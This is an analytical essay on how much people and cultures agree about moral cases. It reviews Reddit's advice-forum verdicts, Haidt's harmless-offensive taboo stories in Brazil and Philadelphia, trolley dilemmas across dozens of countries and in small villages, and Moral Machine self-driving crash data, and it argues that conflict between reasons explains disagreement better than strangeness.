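| Passed judgment on someone | 43% |
| Harmed or offended someone on purpose | 39% |
| Harmed or offended someone by accident | 35% |
| Had an inappropriate private feeling | 28% |
| Failed to do something expected in a relationship | 24% |

These averages measure how harshly users judged each topic, but not how divided they were. The figure for cheating could be 45% even if users had been unanimous about every story. But because only 24% of verdicts on relationships went against the poster, most of those stories can't have split the forum evenly. People often worried about disappointing someone close to them, and strangers usually told them they had done nothing wrong.

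The small gap between deliberate and accidental harm shows how unusual these stories are. In a random sample of harms, the deliberate ones would surely attract much more blame than the accidental ones. But people rarely ask strangers about harm they did deliberately unless they think they had a good reason. Yudkin and colleagues note that the forum probably leaves out extreme and clearly wrong acts.

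Reddit's users are also younger than the general population, so Yudkin and colleagues asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. A second group judged these accounts. The types of dilemma common on the forum tended to be common in this sample too (a correlation of 0.73), and the second group tended to judge the same types harshly as the forum's users did (0.68). The forum's dilemmas therefore seem fairly typical of what Americans worry about, though not of their behavior as a whole.

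### Old issues that still divide countries

Familiarity doesn't seem to remove disagreement between countries either. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in 39 countries whether eight things, including divorce and drinking alcohol, were morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), averaged them by country and topic, and reported a variance of 0.138 (a standard deviation of 0.37).

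If all of that variation came from countries judging the same topic differently, two typical countries would differ by about 0.42. A shift of 21% of a country's people from calling divorce acceptable to calling it unacceptable would produce a gap of that size. The true gap may be smaller, because some of the variation could come from differences between topics. But the strangeness of the cases can't explain it, because people everywhere have long experience of failed marriages and drinking.

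Curry and colleagues cite earlier counts on revenge as evidence that people everywhere value reciprocity. In these counts, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed taking revenge, and 90 of 168 societies thought it legitimate for a family to avenge a relative. In 38 of those 90, it was a moral duty. But almost half of the 168 societies did not accept family vengeance, even though quarrels and killings are familiar parts of human life.

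### Shared considerations, different priorities

People approve almost universally of helping family and returning favours, but they can still disagree this much about ordinary cases, because approving of a kind of behaviour is different from judging a whole case. Suppose a woman misses her best friend's wedding to look after her sick brother. Everyone who hears about it may agree that she owes something to both of them and still disagree about whether she did wrong.

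The ethnographies contain many conflicts like hers. Besides the passage about theft on Chuuk, Curry and colleagues found 18 in which two of their seven values clashed, half of them between family and group. Their impression was that societies shared the same values but ranked them differently. Some put family before the group and others did the reverse, and some insisted on revenge where others put the peace of the group first. They didn't measure this, but the figures on vengeance fit it well.

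Individuals within one country seem to differ in the same way. In *Research Report*, Over and Greenberg asked 359 Americans to rate the immorality of acts from 0 to 5, using a pool of 323 short scenarios. Two AI models had scored each scenario on principles such as dishonesty, disloyalty and emotional pain, and a person decided when the models disagreed. Over and Greenberg then worked out which weights on the principles best predicted each participant's ratings. They settled on 15 principles, though eight or fewer were enough for more than half of the participants. Dishonesty, the most widely used, helped to predict the ratings of 86% of participants.

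This supports the idea that people differ in their priorities, but it can't show that they agree on what counts for or against an act. Over and Greenberg did not allow negative weights, so their method could not have detected someone who thought dishonesty made an act better. A weight of zero is also ambiguous, because someone who cares about dishonesty could still get a zero if related principles already captured that concern.

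They also found that for 77% of the scenarios, at least one participant gave the lowest possible rating and at least one gave the highest. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because about 144 people rated each scenario. If 1% of answers were slips to the wrong end of the scale, about three-quarters of the scenarios would contain at least one. In one scenario, a borrower promises to repay a friend within 30 days while knowing that it will take 90. Of the 130 people who rated it, one gave it 0 and nobody else went below 1.2. Apart from that one person, who may have misclicked, everyone thought the borrower had done something wrong, but they disagreed about how wrong it was.

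People also differ over exceptions. The participants in Barrett's study all heard about acts that harmed someone or broke a rule, but their societies differed over whether an accident or a mistake excused the person. Other exceptions concern whom a rule protects. The Bedouin who took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle could still condemn theft from a neighbour, and Curry and colleagues told their coders that respect for property meant not stealing "from your group at least".

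A shared list of values may be too easy to find. If a society approves of something that seems to break a rule, Curry and colleagues can say that another value outweighed it, which is how they explain the admired thief on Chuuk. Bloom complains that he can't tell what would falsify their theory. The objection has some force, but a society that despised people for returning favours, with no competing value to explain it, would have counted against the theory, and none turned up. The !Kung had no ideal of aggressive bravery, which suggests that a value can be missing from a society's list, but this is a much smaller disagreement than admiring cowardice would have been.

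The two main bodies of evidence are also biased in opposite directions. Ethnographers write down a society's rules, which are usually what its members agree on, while people on the forum write about the cases that made them doubt themselves. The forum therefore makes people seem to disagree more about everyday conduct as a whole than they do, but this makes it a fairer comparison for trolley dilemmas, which also have arguments on both sides. In Railton's informal polls, two randomly chosen respondents would disagree about 42% of the time. For the average forum story, the figure is probably at least a third, although users had five answers to choose from, which gave them more ways to disagree.

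## Harmless taboo stories in Brazil and Philadelphia

Comparing Reddit users with the people in Railton's polls is a rough test of whether agreement falls as cases get stranger, because the two populations differ and answered different questions. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) made a more direct comparison in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* by asking 360 people about ordinary and odd stories in the same interview.

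Haidt and colleagues were trying to settle a dispute about whether morality is always about harm. The psychologist Elliot Turiel held that people everywhere treat an act as a moral matter only if it involves harm, rights or justice. The anthropologist Richard Shweder disagreed, because people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food and clothing as universal obligations, such as the rule that widows must not eat fish. Turiel and his colleagues replied that people there did see harm in this, because they believed fish would arouse a widow, leading her to act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Haidt and colleagues therefore wrote stories about acts that would offend people without hurting anyone, and asked respondents whether they saw a victim.

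### The stories and the questions

The researchers interviewed people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the wealthier south. In each city, they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high social status, and the same numbers of low status. The high-status adults were university students, and the low-status adults were about the same age but had less schooling.

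Three of the stories were meant to be uncontroversial. A girl who wants to use a swing pushes a boy off and hurts him. A boy wears regular clothes to a school that requires a uniform. A man eats every meal with his hands, after washing them, whether he is alone or with others.

Haidt and colleagues called the other five stories "harmless-offensive". A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but doesn't because he is busy. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in a secret hiding place. In the fifth story, which only the adults heard, a man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it.

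After each story, the interviewer asked how wrong the act was, why, whether anyone was hurt, and whether seeing it would bother the respondent. The two other questions, which matter most here, were whether anyone should stop or punish the person and, given one foreign country where people did this very often and another where they never did, whether both customs were OK or one was bad. Haidt and colleagues counted respondents who called one custom bad as judging the act universally wrong.

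### The swing and the dog

Across the six adult groups, 77% to 100% of people wanted someone to stop or punish the girl who pushed the boy off the swing, while 10% to 80% wanted the same for the family that ate its dog. The contrast was sharpest in Philadelphia, where everyone in both adult groups wanted the girl stopped or punished, but 80% of the low-status group and only 10% of the students wanted this for the family. If we picked one person at random from each of those two groups, they would never disagree about the girl but would disagree about the family 74% of the time.

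The other six stories make it harder to believe that agreement collapses when a case gets strange, as these two alone seem to show. The table lists all eight, roughly from most ordinary to oddest. The disagreement columns give the chance that two random members of the same group disagree, averaged over the six adult groups.

| Story | Stop or punish: range across groups | Stop or punish: disagreement within groups | Universally wrong: range across groups | Universally wrong: disagreement within groups |
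|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing | 77–100% | 17% | 50–87% | 36% |
| Uniform | 36–83% | 42% | 7–40% | 26% |
| Eating with hands | 13–53% | 42% | 3–50% | 26% |
| Broken promise | 3–57% | 25% | 20–87% | 38% |
| Flag | 0–63% | 35% | 3–67% | 35% |
| Kissing | 50–87% | 43% | 17–80% | 38% |
| Dog | 10–80% | 40% | 7–60% | 35% |
| Chicken | 27–87% | 37% | 23–87% | 34% |

The groups differed more over punishing the boy without a uniform than over punishing the siblings who kissed. Within groups, people disagreed about the uniform and about eating with one's hands at least as often as about the dog or the chicken. So on punishment, the swing story is the exception, and disagreement over the odd stories looks much like disagreement over the other ordinary ones.

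When the question was whether the acts were universally wrong, members of the same group disagreed about the swing as often as they did about the dog or the chicken. Among the students in Recife, 80% wanted to stop or punish the girl, but only 50% said that one of the two countries had a bad custom. Changing the question increased disagreement about a familiar act, perhaps because some students were reluctant to criticise foreigners.

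The widest range on universal wrongness belongs to the broken promise, the least strange of the five offensive stories.

### What the odd stories have in common

The groups differed more over the offensive stories than over the other three. On punishment, the range across groups averaged 57 points for the offensive stories and 37 for the others. On universal wrongness, it averaged 62 and 39. But the broken promise fits this pattern as well as the chicken does, so strangeness is probably not the cause. In all five stories, someone breaks a rule that many people care about without obviously hurting anyone. The stories separate rule-breaking from harm, the distinction that divided Maya and Tom.

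The uniform story also separates them, because the boy breaks a rule and hurts nobody. People disagreed about whether to punish him, though few thought the rule should hold everywhere. Of the eight stories, only the swing story has someone break a rule and clearly hurt another person. None of the stories is both strange and clearly harmful, so the study can't show whether people would disagree about a strange act with an obvious victim.

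Other answers suggest that people gave different weight to harm and offence. Haidt and colleagues identified four mostly permissive groups: the students in all three cities and the high-status children in Philadelphia. In these groups, people's verdicts on whether an act was universally wrong matched, 66% of the time, their answers about whether anyone was hurt and, 55% of the time, their answers about whether the act would bother them. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56% and 70%. The remaining group was almost evenly divided. The Philadelphia students were permissive even though they said that 65% of the offensive acts would bother them, a higher share than in any adult group in Brazil.

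The students were more lenient overall than their poorer neighbours, but they mostly agreed with them about which acts most called for a response. In all six adult groups, more people wanted to stop or punish the man with the chicken and the kissing siblings than the woman with the flag or the son who broke his promise.

Some respondents may have seen harm that the researchers missed. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who saw no victim and would be bothered by the act, the gap in Philadelphia grew, with the low-status group favouring punishment in 78% of cases and the students in 16%. But *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* points out that the interviewers asked whether "anyone" was "hurt". A respondent who thought the siblings had offended God or damaged the community could truthfully have answered no. If so, the groups disagreed partly about who can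 be harmed, which would be a real disagreement but would have little to do with how unusual the stories were.

People with firm verdicts often struggled to explain them. One child who condemned the woman with the flag suggested, hesitantly, that the rags might clog the drain. *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025) describes a later study in which Haidt and other colleagues had a research assistant argue against people's reasons for condemning taboo acts. Participants ran out of reasons but kept their verdicts, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding. This is some evidence that strange cases don't make people waver, although people who refuse to back down in an argument might still answer a reworded story differently.

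It is also unclear how exotic these stories are. Few people have met a family that ate its dog, but Haidt and colleagues note that every culture has taboos about food and sex. Respondents may have learned as children what to think of incest without ever having to judge a case of it. If so, the kissing story is ordinary when judged by cultural experience.

### Ceilings, small groups and recruitment

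The groups may have differed little on punishment in the swing story partly because of a ceiling effect, since no group can go above 100%. If the odds of favouring punishment are nine times as high in a strict group as in a lenient one, 50% support in the lenient group means 90% in the strict group, a gap of 40 points. At the same ninefold odds, 95% support in the lenient group means more than 99% in the strict group, a gap of only about 4 points. Two groups that differ a lot in strictness can therefore give almost the same answers about a serious enough wrong. But a ceiling can't explain the gap on the dog story in Philadelphia, where the odds of favouring punishment were 36 times as high in the low-status group as among the students.

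With only 30 people in each group, some of the differences could be due to chance. Even if exactly half of the people in all six populations favoured punishment, samples of this size would typically produce a range of about 23 points. The 70-point range for the dog is far too large to be due to chance. But on universal wrongness, the range for the broken promise is only 3 points wider than for the flag or the chicken, a difference of one person in one group. It is safest to conclude that an ordinary story divided the groups about as much as the odd ones did.

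The small number of stories is a bigger limitation. Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, simulated a later experiment with 14 scenarios and found that it had at most a 25% chance of detecting a small effect. Recruiting more than about 250 participants didn't improve that chance, because the result depended too much on which scenarios the experimenters had picked. Haidt and colleagues used only eight stories, so swapping one or two could change the comparison between ordinary and odd cases.

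Recruitment differed between groups too. In Philadelphia, interviewers paid passers-by $3 each, approaching students on a university walkway and low-status adults outside a McDonald's. The Brazilian students were classmates of the interviewers. The low-status adults in Recife came from a night-school class, and those in Porto Alegre were maids, gardeners and other manual labourers in the homes of students who took part. Some of these workers may have felt pressure to sound respectable. In Philadelphia, all the students were white and all the low-status adults were Black, so the results there can't separate status from race. But in Porto Alegre, where everyone was white, the low-status group was still much less permissive than the students.

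The children are a useful check because the researchers recruited all of them through schools. As with the adults, the low-status children condemned the offensive acts more than the high-status children did. They also disagreed widely about ordinary matters. The share who judged it universally wrong to break the uniform rule ranged from 3% to 87%, a wider range than for the dog (27% to 97%). Some of this may come from children trying to please. In pilot interviews, many had condemned everything, so the researchers first taught all the children that some customs can differ between countries. Most of the children in Recife still condemned both foreign schoolchildren without uniforms and foreigners who ate with their hands.

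### Weird, mild or impure

Psychologists later used stories like these to argue that people judge "impure" acts, such as incest or drinking urine, by a different mental process from harmful ones. Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney objected in 2015 that the impure acts in such studies were also weirder and less serious than the harmful ones. For example, poisoning a colleague's coffee and rinsing one's own mouth with urine differ in weirdness and seriousness, as well as in whether they are harmful or impure. According to Sweetman and McManus's account of the results, an act's weirdness was a better predictor of how harshly people judged someone's character than whether the act was harmful or impure.

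Gray and Keeney weren't studying agreement, but their objection also applies to the contrast between the swing and the dog. Seriousness alone could produce that contrast, since nearly everyone wants to intervene in a serious wrong but people can easily disagree about a mild one. The word "impure" doesn't help much to settle whether it does. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed 30 years of research in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* and found about nine meanings of purity, ranging from respecting God to not eating gross things. They think these meanings share only the absence of obvious harm to another person.

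Gray and his colleagues think that people condemn such acts because they see harm in them. *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* reports three studies in which perceived harm accounted for much of the connection between finding an act disgusting and calling it immoral. It is uncertain, however, whether seeing harm leads people to condemn the act. Haidt and colleagues had already suggested in 1993 that people may condemn an act first and then look for a victim, as the child with the clogged drain seemed to do.

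In a reply on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto accept that people appeal to harm more often than to other moral concerns. But they argue that if everything wrong counts as harm, psychologists still have to explain why people see harm in different things. That seems right, though the dispute may not matter much for measuring agreement. Two people who give opposite verdicts on the flag story still disagree, whether one of them sees harm to the nation or only disrespect.

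Later experiments tried to separate weirdness from the type of act. Sweetman and McManus gave 226 people 70 everyday scenarios, each with a harmful and an impure version. In one, a man leaving a subway car either pulls the emergency brake or farts. Each act was either deliberate or accidental. Participants rated deliberate acts about two points worse than accidental ones on a seven-point scale, but this difference was 0.49 points smaller for impure acts than for harmful ones. Intent had also mattered less for food taboos than for theft in Barrett's ten societies. Sweetman and McManus's impure acts were still somewhat weirder than the harmful ones, but adjusting for that only reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.39 points, so weirdness explains little of why intent matters less for impure acts.

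Boots took the opposite approach and made harmful acts weird. In the experiment, 314 people judged harmful, impure and weirdly harmful acts, each in a minor version and one in which the person did more of it or did it more often. They judged harmful acts, weird or not, more severely when there was more harm, but the amount made little difference for impure acts. So people seem to judge a strange act with a clear victim much as they judge a familiar one, as one would expect if they condemn torturing an alien for the same reasons as torturing a human. But this master's project compared average ratings, so it doesn't show how much people agreed about either kind of act.

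## Trolley dilemmas across more than forty countries

Haidt's taboo stories differ from one another in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference divided people. Trolley dilemmas are easier to compare because researchers can keep the number of deaths the same and change only how the one person dies.

### Switch, loop and footbridge

In both the switch and footbridge dilemmas, a man can save five people from a trolley by killing one. He diverts the trolley with a switch in the switch dilemma and pushes a large man into its path in the footbridge dilemma. In the intermediate loop dilemma, he again flips a switch, but the side track curves back towards the five, who survive only because the trolley hits the one person on the loop and stops.

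The cases differ in two ways, one of which is whether the death is a means of saving the five. In the switch dilemma, the rescue would still work if the side track were empty, but on the footbridge it would fail without the large man's body. This distinction comes from the doctrine of double effect, which roughly holds that harm can be permissible as a side effect of a good result but not as the way to achieve it. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of wartime bombing, where the doctrine forbids killing civilians to win the war but can allow bombing a weapons factory even though this will also kill civilians nearby.

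The other feature is personal force, meaning that the man kills with his own physical effort. The footbridge dilemma involves it, but the switch and loop dilemmas don't. Many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop dilemma is intended or only foreseen, even though the rescue depends on that death.

### The same order in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people, collected through the Moral Machine, a website the researchers had built mainly to study self-driving cars. Visitors saw all three dilemmas in random order, in one of ten languages, and chose what the man should do. The researchers kept only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three. The table shows the average share of people in a country who favoured sacrificing the one, and how often two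 randomly chosen people would disagree at that share.

| Dilemma | Death is a means | Personal force | Favour sacrifice | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% | 31% |
| Loop | Arguably | No | 72% | 40% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% | 50% |

The last column slightly overstates disagreement within countries, because real countries lie on both sides of the average. If half the countries had 41% support for the push and half had 61%, two people from the same country would disagree 48% of the time rather than 50%.

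In all 42 countries, support was highest for the switch, lower for the loop and lowest for the footbridge. An earlier project had found nearly the same order in 19 countries. In two of those, slightly more people favoured sacrifice in the loop case than in the switch case, but the samples there were so small (typically 39 people per dilemma) that this was probably chance.

This is strong evidence that countries share a ranking, but it shows less about individuals. With 81% support for the switch and 51% for the push, at least 30% of people must accept the switch and reject the push. But up to 19% could do the opposite without changing either average. Most of the others give the same answer to both, and a yes-or-no question can't show which act they think is worse.

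Awad and colleagues also checked whether the gaps between the dilemmas were the same size in every country by plotting each country's gap against its number of respondents. Estimates from small samples vary more by chance, so a sample of 200 can easily be off by 7 percentage points on a single dilemma, while a sample of 5,000 will rarely be off by more than 1.4. If the true gap is the same everywhere, the points should form a funnel, converging on one value as the samples grow.

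The gap between switch and loop converged, so people in most countries seem to distinguish those two cases to about the same degree. The gap between loop and footbridge did not converge, and it varied even more among the countries with large samples, so chance can't explain the variation. Respondents in different countries agreed that the push was worse but differed in how much worse they found it.

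### Who answered, and why countries differ

The people who use such a website are not typical of their countries. Among the roughly 20,000 respondents who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32, 73% had been to college, and 36% were all three. They also leaned left and were mostly not religious. Their age matters particularly for the footbridge result, because younger people accept the push more than older people do. Awad and colleagues cite research that puts acceptance of sacrifice in such dilemmas at about 45–60% among people born after 1990. Some of the variation between countries could also reflect which of their citizens found the website.

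Which case is more divisive can depend on who is sampled. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, cite an earlier survey in which 81% of Americans but only 52% of Chinese respondents would flip the switch, and 39% and 22%, respectively, would push the man. Both groups were less willing to push the man than to flip the switch. At those rates, two random Americans would disagree more often about the push (48%) than about the switch (31%). Two random Chinese respondents would disagree less often about the push (34%) than about the switch (50%), since most of them rejected pushing.

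Comparisons between the United States and China may exaggerate the difference between East and West, though. In the Moral Machine data, Americans were among the Western respondents most willing to sacrifice one person to save others, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in Asia.

Awad and colleagues favor explaining these differences by relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with a measure of it, higher mobility correlated with more support for sacrifice (0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge), and the correlations remained after adjusting for wealth, religiosity and individualism. Earlier research had found that people trust someone less if that person endorses sacrifice, as Railton's respondents did with a friend who pushed the man. Losing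 people's trust is worse where friends are hard to replace, so people there may be more reluctant to express support for sacrifice, or even to support it privately.

The explanation is plausible, but the opposite prediction would have been plausible too. Where people can easily change friends, they have to compete to be chosen, which might make them more anxious to seem trustworthy. The pattern also comes mostly from Asian countries. The correlations among them are very high (0.83 to 0.95), but the reported statistics imply that only six Asian countries were included.

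Jiang and Harvey's study gives some evidence that reputation matters. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese people to estimate how many people out of 100 would find each sacrifice acceptable, and how likely they would be to do it themselves. Both groups gave higher figures for other people's acceptance than for their own willingness. The groups' estimates of acceptance did not differ significantly, but the Chinese participants were less willing to flip the switch. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove. In earlier research, the most common reason Chinese participants gave for not flipping the switch was that they had no right to intervene.

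If that is right, some of the gap between countries reflects caution rather than different views of what is acceptable. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the two groups' patterns was barely significant and the Chinese participants were much younger (27 on average, compared with 40). Jiang and Harvey also didn't ask participants whether they themselves found the sacrifice acceptable, so the two groups could still disagree about that.

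### Force and intention in 45 countries

The loop and the footbridge differ in more than personal force. For example, the man on the bridge isn't on the tracks, so he may seem less involved in the danger. Bago and colleagues separated these features more cleanly in a study of 27,502 participants in 45 countries. They sorted the participants into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. In one comparison, a man falls from the footbridge and stops the trolley in both versions, but in one the killer uses his own strength and in the other he operates a switch. Participants rated how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 9.

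Personal force lowered the average rating in every cluster, by about 0.6 points in the West, 0.9 in the East and 1.1 in the South. It also did so in a story about a speedboat and drowning swimmers. Making the death a means instead of a side effect also lowered the ratings in every cluster. A smaller study, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, had found that both Russians and Westerners drew these two distinctions.

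The results were less clear on whether personal force matters more when the death is also a means. In the West, the evidence that it does was overwhelming. In the South, the result depended on the story and on which participants the researchers counted, and in the East the main analysis was inconclusive. But Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 usable participants per cluster and ended up with 690 in the South and 323 in the East, so they may have had too few people to detect the effect. Participants in those clusters also more often said the dilemmas confused them (19% in the East, against 9% in the West). The researchers had expected people in collectivist cultures to react more strongly to force and intention, but found no good evidence of that.

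The main analysis excluded 81% of the sample, most often because participants already knew about dilemmas of this kind, as 53% did. For those people, the trolley problem is arguably no longer so exotic. The effects of force and intention remained when the researchers included them, so people don't seem to draw these distinctions just because the problem is new to them. The averages don't show whether people who knew the problem agreed with one another more.

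### Villages in Nicaragua and Papua

Almost everyone in these large studies used the internet. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, interviewed people in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. Few villagers know much about trolleys, but many households keep cows, so Winking and Koster also wrote versions about a cattle stampede. A man could close a gate, which would turn the herd away from five men and towards one, or push a man off a fence into the herd's path. About 30 people answered each version:

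| What the villager could do | Would do it: trolley | Would do it: stampede |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the danger towards one man (switch or gate) | 94% | 94% |
| Push a man into its path | 78% | 62% |

The villagers supported sacrifice more than people in nearly all of the 42 countries did. Their comments suggest why. Many said simply that it was better for one to die than five. One said of burying five people, "It's a lot of work to bury all of them," and others mentioned the children five dead men would leave behind.

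A second study asked 120 villagers to rate the man's decision from "very bad" to "very good". At least 60% rated it good or very good in every version. The push scored only slightly below the switch or gate, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The villagers may share the usual ranking only weakly, or the five-point scale may have been too coarse to show it. Their answers were also somewhat unstable. Among those who answered in two rounds of the first study, the share refusing to act rose from 9% to 28%, although many had a different dilemma the second time.

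The Yali of the Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, gave nearly the opposite answers. According to Winking and Koster, an earlier team found that the Yali chose to sacrifice the one man less often than any population studied before. Many feared that his relatives would take revenge. Researchers had described a choice between five lives and one to both communities, but the Yali may have weighed the consequences as carefully as the Nicaraguan villagers and also counted the deaths that a feud could cause.

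Populations therefore differ more than the web surveys suggest, and some of the difference is about what would happen next, which the usual wording of the dilemmas leaves out.

### Unequal agreement about equally strange cases

The switch, loop and footbridge are about equally remote from daily life. Hardly anyone has had to divert a runaway railway car with a switch or stop one with someone's body. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, the philosopher Guy Kahane calls such dilemmas "complex, far-fetched, and often convoluted", which fits all three. Yet in the 42-country data, the chance that two people disagree is 31% for the switch and 50% for the footbridge. Strangeness can't explain much of that difference if the cases are about equally strange.

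Conflict explains the split better. Saving five lives counts in favour of acting in every version, but the footbridge version also involves using a man as a means and killing him by hand, which both count against acting. Bago and colleagues showed separately that each feature makes the act less acceptable to people in all three clusters, so we don't have to infer this from the split.

Adding reasons against an act increases disagreement only while most people approve of the act, because it makes the split more even. Once most people disapprove, further reasons against it should reduce disagreement. That would explain why the Chinese respondents in the earlier survey agreed more about the push than about the switch. How much the reasons in a case conflict depends partly on what a population cares about, so the most divisive case in one country may not be the most divisive in another.

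The footbridge case is arguably stranger than the switch case, since diverting a railway car is ordinary engineering and stopping one with a heavy man is not. The stampede version poses the same choice in a setting the villagers know much better, so it comes closest in this literature to changing familiarity while keeping the conflict the same. If strangeness divided people, the villagers should have agreed more about the stampede than about the trolley, but they did not. Two random villagers would disagree about the push 34% of the time in the trolley version and 47% in the stampede version, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. By contrast, replacing the gate with a push raised disagreement about the stampede from 11% to 47%. In the second study, individual ratings were also about as spread out for the stampede as for the trolley.

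One village is limited evidence, and a stampede that threatens exactly five men is itself unusual. We also can't tell from the three trolley cases whether strangeness adds the same amount of disagreement to all of them, because none of them is ordinary. But if it does, the amount may be small. The 31% for the switch is no higher than the figure for the average quarrel on the Reddit forum, which is at least a third, though the forum's users had more answers to choose from.

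People may also disagree about whether to intervene at all. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a version in which a man is about to fall off the bridge and stop the trolley unless someone grabs his arm. A person who objects to sacrificing him should grab it, while someone who just prefers not to intervene would let him fall. Both would refuse to push him in the ordinary footbridge dilemma, so the figures can hide this disagreement.

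### Imagined trolleys and real shocks

Many critics have doubted that answers to such stories predict much about how people would act. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this by showing 192 students at Ghent University two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, a painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students only read about the choice.

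Of the students in front of the cages, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who only read about the choice. Two random students would therefore disagree 27% of the time about the real choice and 45% of the time about the imagined one. This suggests that surveys may overstate how much people would disagree in a real emergency, even a very unusual one. But the students were deciding whether to harm a mouse, not whether to kill a person, and on average they thought it slightly more likely than not that the shocks were fake.

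All the students had earlier rated ten imaginary dilemmas, and the more famous result concerns how well those ratings predicted their choices. Each extra point of approval for sacrifice, on a five-point scale, about doubled the odds that a student would press the button in the imagined version (an odds ratio of 2.14). For the real button, the ratio was only 1.35, which was not statistically significant. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), a reply to critics, says the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imagined version. However, the published figures imply a margin of error from about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-button ratio. That range easily includes 2.14, so the experiment didn't show that the link disappears when the choice is real.

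Later experiments have linked answers to trolley questions with choices that have real consequences. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 players had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier, and those answers helped predict whose money they would destroy. Losing a dollar is far less serious than losing a life, but the result suggests that people's answers to trolley questions reflect something lasting about them.

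Bostyn and other colleagues then replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and giving it to a third person instead. The paper reports that answers to the usual imaginary dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

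A weak link between answers and conduct matters more for predicting behaviour than for studying agreement. People can sincerely judge that the man should not push and still panic, or push, when the time comes. But the shock experiment also showed that a real situation easily brings in considerations that the stories leave out. Some participants spared the person sitting alone because the other two at least had each other. After watching the first shocks, everyone faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision, mostly so that the same people wouldn't suffer twice.

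## Self-driving car crashes and the Moral Machine

A self-driving car whose brakes have failed poses much the same problem as a runaway trolley, except that someone has to decide the answer in advance and program it into the car. The Moral Machine, the website that supplied the 42-country trolley data, mainly collects opinions about such crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The crashes varied in nine ways but shared the same unusual setting, so the results help to show which differences between victims people disagree about when the strangeness of the case stays about the same.

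### Two groups and no third option

Each dilemma showed a car with sudden brake failure. It would kill one group of one to five characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Users could only click on the outcome they preferred. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate people's survey answers, gives an example in which a car that stays on course will kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it will kill its passengers, who are a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman.

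Six of the nine factors concerned the victims: their number, age, sex and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether they were fit or overweight. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two on each of the first six factors and one random dilemma. The software varied the other three factors throughout.

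### What an advantage of 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues summarised each factor by its average marginal component effect. This is the difference between how often users spared groups with some attribute and how often they spared groups with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the effect was 0.49 in favour of the young.

In the dilemmas about age, one group was always younger than the other, both were the same size, and users had to spare exactly one of them. The two shares therefore add up to 1 and differ by 0.49:

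share sparing the younger group = (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 74.5%

share sparing the older group = (1 − 0.49) / 2 = 25.5%

So users spared the younger group about three times in four. "Younger" could mean children rather than adults, or adults rather than the elderly.

If every age dilemma split users 74.5 to 25.5, two random users would disagree 38% of the time. The true rate is probably a little lower, because some dilemmas must have been more one-sided than others. The rate is close to that for the average quarrel on the Reddit forum and well below the 50% for the footbridge dilemma.

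The size of an effect also depends on how the researchers pair the groups. Awad and colleagues point out that if half of the age dilemmas had paired groups of similar age, the effect would have been about half as large, even with no change in anyone's preferences.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The dilemmas about pets are a rare example of strange cases with little conflict, since most people care about a dog but much less than about a person. Users agreed more about sparing humans over pets than about sparing the young over the old, although the brake failures were equally strange in both. Conflict therefore explains the difference better than strangeness does, as it did for the switch and footbridge cases.

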